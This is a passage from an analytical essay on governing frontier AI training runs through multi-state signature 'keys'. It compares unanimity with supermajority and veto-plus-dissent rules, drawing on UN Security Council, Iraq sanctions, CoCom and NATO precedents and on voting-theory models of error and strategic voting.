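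These cases are a small part of the veto record, but the record is a poor guide to how often states trade their vetoes. A state that gets what it wants has no reason to cast a veto, so the record omits most successful bargains. It doesn't include cases like China's in November 1990, when China abstained on the resolution that authorized force against Iraq and its foreign minister met President George H. W. Bush at the White House the next day. The United States had avoided such meetings since the killings around Tiananmen Square the year before.

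The choice of a secretary-general, which needs nine votes and the consent of all five permanent members, offers more opportunities to extract concessions. By 30 November 2026 the council had held ten straw polls on who should succeed António Guterres in January. In the tenth, the Costa Rican candidate Rebeca Grynspan had eleven votes in favour and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Two of the four came from permanent members. In *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (Massoud, 2026), a former UN adviser suggested that states with vetoes might be trying to extract commitments from the candidates. This is one person's opinion, and the two permanent members may simply dislike Grynspan.

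### Payments to members without a veto

States also pay for votes that carry no veto. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker compared the aid that developing countries received before, during and after their two-year terms on the council. During a country's term, its aid rose by 59% from the United States and by 8% from the UN. The typical member received about $16 million a year more from the United States, and about $45 million more in years when the council dealt with major crises. The extra aid began around the time a country won its seat and disappeared soon after it left, which is hard to explain by anything other than the seat.

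Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found a similar pattern in loans from the IMF, where the United States has the most votes. Their *Global Horse Trading* (2009) studied 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that elected members of the council were more likely to have an IMF programme. In a later study of 314 loan agreements, they found that these members faced about 30% fewer conditions than other borrowers.

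None of the countries in these studies could block a resolution alone, so the payments are evidence that states buy votes but little evidence of what a veto is worth. They also show that replacing unanimity with a supermajority would not stop states from trading favours for votes in an AI scheme. In the nine-key example with two rival blocs, a 5-of-9 rule made the two neutral states the obvious ones to pay.

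The amounts are small, though. The United States usually had several members to choose from, so none could charge much for its vote, as the theory predicts when votes are replaceable. An extra $45 million would be a minor expense for a project that spends billions on chips.

Powerful states can also punish a state for its vote. When Yemen, then an elected member, voted against using force in Iraq in 1990, an American diplomat told its ambassador that this would be the most expensive vote he ever cast. The United States then cut off about $70 million in aid. A small keyholder might therefore sign because it is afraid to refuse, whatever the threshold.

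### Holds on exports to Iraq

The Security Council mostly votes on general policies. The work of the committee it set up in 1990 to run the sanctions on Iraq was more like licensing training runs, because the committee decided on individual transactions.

From the end of 1996, Iraq could sell oil and use the money for food, medicine and other civilian goods. A company that wanted to supply such goods submitted its contract through its government, and UN staff sent it to the committee, which included all fifteen members of the Security Council. Any one member, including the elected ones, could put a contract on hold, and the hold lasted until that member lifted it.

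By 2002, contracts worth about $5 billion were on hold. The United States had placed most of the holds, and Britain most of the rest. They usually argued that Iraq might use the goods to make weapons. Chlorine, for example, can purify water or poison people. Many of these concerns were probably sincere. AI raises the same difficulty, since one large model could be useful for both medicine and cyberattacks.

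But the United States also seems to have used holds to bargain. In *Cool War* (2002), Joy Gordon, a philosopher who has studied the committee, described how American officials released contracts with Chinese and Russian companies while seeking those governments' support for changes to the sanctions. The goods had not become any safer. A keyholder could similarly refuse licences to several of a rival's developers, then offer to grant them in exchange for something else.

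The committee's members could stop any contract, but they concentrated on possible weapons, even though UN staff had warned them about suspicious prices. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, reported in 2005 that Iraq had collected about $1.5 billion in kickbacks from its suppliers. More keyholders would not necessarily make checks on a training run more thorough, since each might look only for what worried it.

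The committee's default also made it somewhat harder to hold out for concessions than it would be with chips. A contract went ahead unless a member objected in time, and the other members knew who had objected. With chips, a state could hold out without ever announcing a refusal.

In May 2002 the Security Council agreed on a list of goods with possible military uses. Contracts for anything not on the list no longer needed the committee's approval, so members had fewer contracts they could hold up in exchange for concessions. AI keyholders could do the same by writing a ruleset that permits ordinary large runs and asking for separate signatures only for unusual ones.

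### Technology exports in the Cold War

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) gave each member a veto over technology sales for more than forty years. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep useful technology from the Soviet Union and other communist states, and by the end it had seventeen members. The members agreed on lists of restricted goods. If a company wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country, its government had to ask the other members for an exception, and any of them could refuse.

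Most requests for exceptions succeeded, which suggests that a system of individual vetoes can handle a steady flow of routine cases. However, the members were allies with a common opponent, and the United States often applied for exceptions itself. A government that expected to need exceptions for its own companies had an incentive to be reasonable about other members' requests.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States refused until 1989 to approve exceptions for major sales to the Soviet Union. It used its veto to put pressure on the Soviet Union rather than to extract concessions from its allies. European companies suspected, however, that American officials delayed European sales to help American competitors. It is difficult to know how often this happened, because a security objection to a European computer would usually also help an American company.

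CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish its members, so they could ignore a veto if it harmed them too much. In 1957 Britain relaxed the stricter limits that applied to trade with China, against American wishes, and other members followed. The risk of being ignored must have limited what any member could demand in return for its approval. If chips enforced the decisions, an applicant could not go ahead without a required signature, so a state with a veto could demand more.

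CoCom's members, who had let their allies veto their exports, dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, their former opponent, but gives it no veto, since each government decides on its own exports.

### Sweden's application to NATO

States with a veto openly bargained over Sweden's recent attempt to join NATO. Sweden and Finland applied in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Every existing member had to ratify their applications. Most did so within a few months, but Turkey accused both countries, especially Sweden, of sheltering Kurdish militants, and objected to their limits on arms exports to Turkey.

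Sweden relaxed its arms restrictions, amended its constitution and passed a new law against taking part in terrorist organizations. It also promised to support closer relations between Turkey and the European Union. Turkey approved Finland's NATO membership in March 2023 but delayed Sweden's. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan linked Sweden's membership to Turkey's request to buy F-16 fighter jets from the United States. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's membership on 23 January 2024. Three days later the US State Department approved the sale of the jets and related equipment, worth about $23 billion.

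Hungary was the last NATO member to ratify Sweden's accession. It did so on 26 February 2024, three days after its prime minister announced a deal to buy four Swedish Gripen fighters. Sweden joined on 7 March.

Turkey's demands about Kurdish militants concerned its own security and were somewhat relevant to a military alliance, but its demand for jets had nothing to do with whether Sweden would be a good ally. The jets also came from the United States rather than Sweden, which suggests that a state with a veto over a training run would seek concessions from whoever cared most about the run and could grant them. That could be the developer's investors, its home government or an allied state.

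Turkey could hold out for twenty months partly because it lost so little by waiting. A state asked to license someone else's training run would also lose little. Suppose a developer has a $50 billion cluster that will be obsolete in five years. The cluster loses about $27 million in value every day, and although the chips could do smaller jobs in the meantime, the developer would soon be willing to pay a lot for approval. A state with no frontier developers of its own would lose almost nothing by withholding it.

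But Turkey did approve both applications, and Sweden became a member. Turkey was under pressure from other NATO states throughout and would need their cooperation in future. A wider relationship lets a state demand unrelated favours, but it also makes the state consider what its partners will remember. Keyholders who met only to license training runs would have fewer ways to reward or punish each other.

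### Why accept vetoes anyway

The founders of the UN knew that permanent members might abuse the veto, but they thought losing those states would be worse. The League of Nations had suffered without the United States, and nobody expected a great power to send its army to enforce a decision it had opposed. The veto also lets the permanent members stop each other from going too far, which Security Council Report describes as a way of preventing conflict between them.

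No permanent member has left the UN in more than eighty years. Japan left the League in 1933 after the other members condemned its conquest of Manchuria. The League's rules required unanimity but did not count the votes of states involved in the dispute, so Japan could not veto the condemnation. One departure cannot prove that a veto would have kept Japan in, and the permanent members have other reasons to value the UN. Still, the contrast fits the argument that major states should have a veto over AI rules because they would otherwise refuse to join.

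The veto has been less successful at preventing the use of force. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 and the United States led the invasion of Iraq in 2003, both without authorization from the UN Security Council, because permanent members would have blocked it. A state that failed to get a licence for a training run could likewise try to train the model on chips outside the scheme. If it succeeded, the veto would have kept it in the agreement without making it comply.

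Efforts to make states more careful with their vetoes have not achieved much. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. But permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986. Having to explain a veto in public does not seem to deter a state that is protecting an ally, since it is often proud to do so. It might do more to deter a state from demanding fighter jets in return for its approval, because that is harder to defend publicly. An AI scheme could require written reasons for every refusal, but a state could avoid giving them by delaying its answer.

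## Whether a wrong approval costs more than a wrong refusal

Keyholders who bargain over a training run also have to judge whether it is safe. They can wrongly approve an unsafe run or wrongly refuse a safe one. If a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal, they should want stronger evidence before a run goes ahead, and requiring more signatures is one way to get it.

How many more signatures to require depends on how well the keyholders judge safety. Suppose first that they all want the same thing, judge independently and sign whenever they think a run is safe.

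### Deriving the threshold

Before anyone examines a run, it is safe with probability q. Each of the n keyholders then makes its own assessment, which is correct with probability p. A wrong approval is R times as bad as a wrong refusal.

The odds that the run is safe start at q/(1 − q). A favourable assessment multiplies them by p/(1 − p), because a safe run gets one with probability p and an unsafe run with probability 1 − p. An unfavourable assessment divides them by the same amount. If k of the n assessments are favourable, the odds become

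q/(1 − q) × [p/(1 − p)]²ᵏ⁻ⁿ

Approval is worthwhile if these odds are at least R. For example, if a wrong approval costs 100 times as much as a wrong refusal, the run should be at least 100 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives

k ≥ n/2 + ln[R(1 − q)/q] / (2 ln[p/(1 − p)])

The best threshold m is the smallest whole number that satisfies this condition. This rule is a special case of a formula that *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) derives for committees whose members may differ in ability.

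If nine keyholders are each right 80% of the time and 90% of proposed runs are safe, the formula gives 4.5 + 0.87 = 5.37 for R = 100, so the best threshold is six. For R = 10,000, it gives 7.03, so the best threshold is eight. If wrongly refusing a run costs $1 billion in lost time, these values of R correspond to accidents costing $100 billion and $10 trillion.

Less reliable keyholders need a higher threshold. If they are right 70% of the time and R = 10,000, the formula gives a threshold of 8.64, so all nine must sign. If they are right 60% of the time, the threshold is 13.1, which is more than the number of keyholders, so they should refuse every run, even one that all of them think is safe.

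The next table shows the effect of each threshold when p = 0.8. The last two columns give the average loss from mistakes per request, counting a wrong refusal as 1.

| Signatures required | Safe runs approved | Unsafe runs approved | Average cost, R = 100 | Average cost, R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 2.0% | 0.21 | 19.6 |
| 6 of 9 | 91% | 0.3% | 0.11 | 3.14 |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 0.03% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
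| 8 of 9 | 44% | 0.002% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 9 of 9 | 13% | 0.00005% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Under unanimity, an unsafe run passes about once in two million times, but so do only 13% of safe runs. Refusing every request would cost 0.90 on average, so unanimity is only slightly better than a complete ban. (These figures leave out the costs of delay and of being outvoted, which earlier sections covered.)

The keyholders don't need to know R very precisely. At p = 0.8, R must be 16 times higher to justify requiring one more signature, so a threshold of seven is best for any R between about 600 and 9,000. Their own accuracy, p, is harder to estimate, because governments have no record of judging AI training runs together.

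The formula also gives a margin rather than a fixed fraction. With R = 10,000 and p = 0.8, signatures must outnumber refusals by at least seven if n is odd. Approval then takes 8 of 9 keyholders, but only 14 of 21 or 54 of 101. A treaty that required eight-ninths of the votes would therefore become too strict as new members joined, provided that they judged independently.

If some keyholders judge better than others, their votes should count for more. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) shows that the best rule is generally weighted voting with a threshold. If each state is equally accurate on safe and unsafe runs, its weight should be proportional to ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that it judges correctly. A state that is right 90% of the time should have about 2.6 times as many votes as one that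 is right 70% of the time. This argument for weighted voting is separate from the one about who pays, and it could favour a small state with an excellent testing institute.

### Allies who share one assessment

Nine signatures are much weaker evidence if several of the signers relied on the same report. In the earlier example with a bloc of four, a rival bloc of three and two neutral states, if each bloc makes one assessment and all its members follow it, the nine votes reflect four independent assessments.

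Under a 6-of-9 rule, an unsafe run now passes if both blocs misjudge it, or if the larger bloc and both neutral states do. With p = 0.8, this happens 4.6% of the time, about 15 times as often as with nine independent assessments. For R = 100, the best threshold rises from six to eight, but the average cost is still 0.49, compared with 0.11 for independent assessments. For R = 10,000, the keyholders should refuse every run, because even nine signatures reflect only four assessments, which can raise the odds of safety to at most 2,304 to 1.

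A shared blind spot has a similar effect. Suppose 1% of unsafe runs have a danger that nobody's tests can find, so they look exactly like safe runs. If 90% of all runs are safe, the odds that a run is safe can never exceed 900 to 1, even if a hundred states sign, so no threshold is high enough for R = 10,000. The keyholders would reduce the risk more by paying for different kinds of tests than by requiring more signatures.

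*When Consensus Acquits* argues that complete agreement can be a reason for suspicion if someone may have captured the judges. Its example is the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. A similar rule would be hard to apply to AI training because colluding states could arrange for one of them to refuse. Still, nine quick approvals from governments that all depend on the applicant's country should provide little reassurance.

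### States with something to gain

States may also vote for what benefits them, whatever they think about safety. If the larger bloc in the example always signs for its own members' runs, a 6-of-9 rule requires only two signatures from the other five states. If each of those five independently judges correctly with probability p = 0.8, at least two will approve an unsafe run 26% of the time.

The remedy is to leave the four automatic signatures out of the calculation. With five states actually assessing the run and R = 100, the formula requires four favourable assessments. Adding the four automatic signatures makes the threshold eight of nine. An unsafe run then passes 0.7% of the time and a safe one 74% of the time. Excluding the applicant's allies from the vote would be simpler, although those allies would probably demand the same exclusion for their rivals' allies.

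A state that refuses every run also provides no evidence about whether a run is safe. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's formula gives zero weight to a voter who is equally likely to object to safe and unsafe runs. Under unanimity, however, that state blocks every run, while under 6-of-9 the other eight would still approve 80% of safe runs.

Even a state that judges honestly may have a different R. It might lose nothing, or even benefit, if a rival's safe run is stopped. Its R would then be effectively infinite, so no evidence of safety would persuade it to sign.

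Other states would struggle to tell a self-interested refusal from real concern, because governments usually defend their votes by appealing to the common good. When the United States vetoed a UN resolution against Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues cite this veto as one that might reflect both a different interest and a different estimate of what is good for everyone.

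### Why honest keyholders might sign against their own judgment

The analysis so far assumes that keyholders sign only when they think a run is safe. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that under a unanimity rule, people who all want the right result may still have reason to vote against their own judgment. They studied juries that can convict only if every juror votes guilty. A conviction corresponds to approving a run, and convicting an innocent defendant to approving an unsafe one.

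Under a 9-of-9 rule, a keyholder's decision matters only if the other eight sign, since any one refusal blocks the run. Suppose a keyholder's assessment is unfavourable and the other eight sign only when theirs are favourable. Its decision then matters only when all eight of the other assessments are favourable. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the odds that the run is safe, given those eight assessments and the keyholder's own, are about 147,000 to 1. If R = 100, the keyholder should sign despite its doubts.

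But the other keyholders can reason the same way, and the more they do, the weaker the evidence their signatures provide. The keyholders reach an equilibrium when one with an unfavourable assessment gains nothing by changing how often it signs. For R = 100, this happens when keyholders with unfavourable assessments sign about 44% of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Safe runs approved | Unsafe runs approved |
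|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9, everyone votes honestly | 91% | 0.31% |
| 9 of 9, everyone votes honestly | 13% | 0.00005% |
| 9 of 9, everyone votes strategically | 34% | 0.48% |

When keyholders vote strategically, unanimity lets through more unsafe runs than the 6-of-9 rule and also stops more safe ones. As the number of keyholders grows under unanimity, the share of unsafe runs that pass rises towards 0.64%, because each keyholder has more reason to think that its own doubts are mistaken. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the persistence of this kind of error in large groups.

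The result depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With R = 10,000, strategic keyholders under unanimity would approve slightly fewer unsafe runs than honest keyholders would under the best threshold, 8-of-9. But they would also approve only 17% of safe runs, compared with 44% for the honest keyholders.

When keyholders are equally able, the best threshold also gives none of them a reason to vote dishonestly. Under 6-of-9 with R = 100, a keyholder's decision matters only if exactly five of the other eight sign. Its own assessment then determines whether approval is worthwhile, so the keyholder should vote according to that assessment. According to Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks proved in 1996 that when voters are equally able, honest voting is rational if and only if the rule is the best one. When abilities differ, honest voting under an equal-vote rule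 is rational only if it is the best such rule, and even then the least able voters may do better by sometimes voting against their own judgment.

People do vote strategically in experiments. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), under a unanimity rule, many members of groups of three or six voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information suggested innocence. But the groups made fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

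Governments might be less willing than these volunteers to sign against their own experts' advice. The model assumes that voters care only about the result, but if a run caused a disaster, each government that approved it would have its signature on record, and its experts' warning might also become public. This gives governments a reason to refuse even when signing would be better for everyone.

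### What talking changes

If the keyholders could share their assessments truthfully before voting, the threshold would matter much less. All nine would know how many assessments were favourable, and if they agreed about R they would all want the same decision. Peter Coughlan showed in 2000 that such discussion can solve the problem with unanimity, but only if the voters have very similar preferences. Austen-Smith and Feddersen later found that when voters are unsure what the others want, honest discussion is especially difficult if each has a veto. Feddersen says in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that unanimity does not seem to encourage discussion as much as some people had thought.

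Discussion also takes time. Saral, who studied the question in experiments with groups of five, argues that if talking is a burden, people stop once they have enough votes. A high threshold might then lead to more discussion, because more keyholders have to be convinced.

States may be unable or unwilling to share what they know. Sharing classified information may even be illegal, as Bouton points out in *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?* Early in 1994, several governments and officials had intelligence that militias in Rwanda were training and hiding weapons, and that someone was compiling lists of Tutsis in the capital. According to Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, nobody shared this intelligence with the Security Council when it was making key decisions before the genocide. A government that had found a weakness in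 a rival's AI model by spying on the developer would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

### One mistaken state is enough

Very low thresholds have the opposite problem to unanimity. If any one of nine keyholders could approve a run, and each was right 80% of the time, an unsafe run would pass 87% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful action goes ahead if even one party overestimates its value.

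"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" models each person's estimate of an action's value as the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the value is positive. The chance that at least one person thinks so is 58% in a group of five and 79% in a group of nine. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many others could have done the same but had not.

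Giving every keyholder a veto produces the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Under unanimity, the keyholder with the lowest estimate decides, so a safe run is refused 87% of the time, exactly as often as an unsafe one is approved under a 1-of-9 rule. Bostrom and colleagues describe the two cases as formally equivalent and use the Security Council as an example of the veto case.

They suggest that someone who knows about the curse should demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and each of four people only if they estimate it at more than 1. Similarly, someone with a veto should object only if their doubts are unusually strong.

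This closely resembles the strategic voting that Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe, but here it is a remedy. Both views are right about the nine keyholders. With R = 100, strategic voting reduces the average loss under unanimity from 0.78 to 0.64, because states approve many safe runs they would otherwise have refused. But the average loss under a 6-of-9 rule is only 0.11, so changing the rule helps much more than asking states to use their vetoes sparingly.

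Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote, which in effect follows the middle estimate instead of an extreme one. They note that it corrects for bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. A vote limited to those able to act excludes anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. Similarly, a scheme that gave keys only to states with frontier AI developers would leave out governments that had avoided frontier AI because they considered it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a state that intends to ignore the result should have a vote.

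An obvious objection is that people who acted against the majority have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, and concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. They suggest that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones, and that past societies may have had too much conformity for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* starts from their concession. For AI training, the objection is best understood as a claim about two numbers, q and the harm done by wrong refusals. If bold projects usually turn out well, at least one of these is higher than it seems, which would lower the best threshold.

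### A majority rule with a separate veto

Under unanimity, a state with mild doubts must either approve a run or block it. Bouton and colleagues propose a rule that lets each member consent, dissent or veto. A proposal passes if at least k members consent and nobody vetoes it. A state can then register its doubts without deciding the result, and can still veto a run if it needs to.

They illustrate this with three members who have to decide on a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each member's information is right two-thirds of the time. Under unanimity, members with unfavourable information sometimes consent anyway, and the group makes the correct choice about 65% of the time. With the third option, they can dissent, and the reform passes if two consent and nobody vetoes it. The group then chooses correctly about 74% of the time, which is the best that anyone could do with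 this information. (The paper says that members make the right decision about 88% of the time under unanimity, but this appears to be the ratio of 65% to 74%.)

Some members in the model oppose the reform whatever the evidence. They block it under either rule, so the middle option makes a difference only when there are no such members. Bouton and colleagues conclude that no member should object to replacing unanimity with their rule, even after learning which side it is on, because the change helps the other members and leaves these opponents no worse off. They also show that if the other members agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, some value of k uses their information as well as possible. The model has a second equilibrium, which they consider less plausible, in which nobody uses the middle option and the results are the same as under unanimity.

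For the nine keyholders with R = 100, the best rule of this kind would require six consents and no vetoes. If every keyholder judged honestly and vetoed only runs that threatened its own interests, the scheme would approve 91% of safe runs, the same share as under 6-of-9. But a rival that refused every run under unanimity would also veto every run under this rule. The opponents in the model also do not behave like a state that wants its own developer's run to go ahead whatever the risk. The third option therefore helps states that are unsure about a run, but it does not reconcile states that want opposite things.

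Bouton and colleagues suggest a variation that might help when a single state is stubborn. A proposal would pass if a majority consented and no more than a fixed number of members registered a strong objection. With a limit of one, no state could block a run alone, but two strong objections would stop it even if the other seven states agreed. Bouton and colleagues expect this rule to have similar advantages but have not proved that it does.

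Bouton and colleagues also ran experiments, reported in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016). Majority rule with a veto did better than unanimity, and the theory of strategic voting predicted people's behaviour fairly well. But some people seemed to vote sincerely rather than strategically, and the way the veto option was presented affected the result. A treaty that described dissent as a normal answer and a veto as an emergency measure might therefore work better than one that only listed three choices.

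The Security Council treats abstentions by its permanent members similarly. According to Bouton and colleagues, it passed 300 resolutions between 1946 and 1997, over 28% of the total, without all five voting in favour. In December 1973 it passed one on which all five abstained. The European Union has had a related rule for foreign policy since the Treaty of Amsterdam (1997). A member can formally abstain without blocking a decision, but the decision fails if more than a third of the members abstain this way.

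A chip could enforce the six-consent rule for nine keyholders by requiring each of them to sign either a consent or a dissent, much like the signed abstentions suggested earlier. A state that had not finished its assessment would still block the run by not signing, unless it had agreed in advance to sign a dissent whenever it ran out of time.
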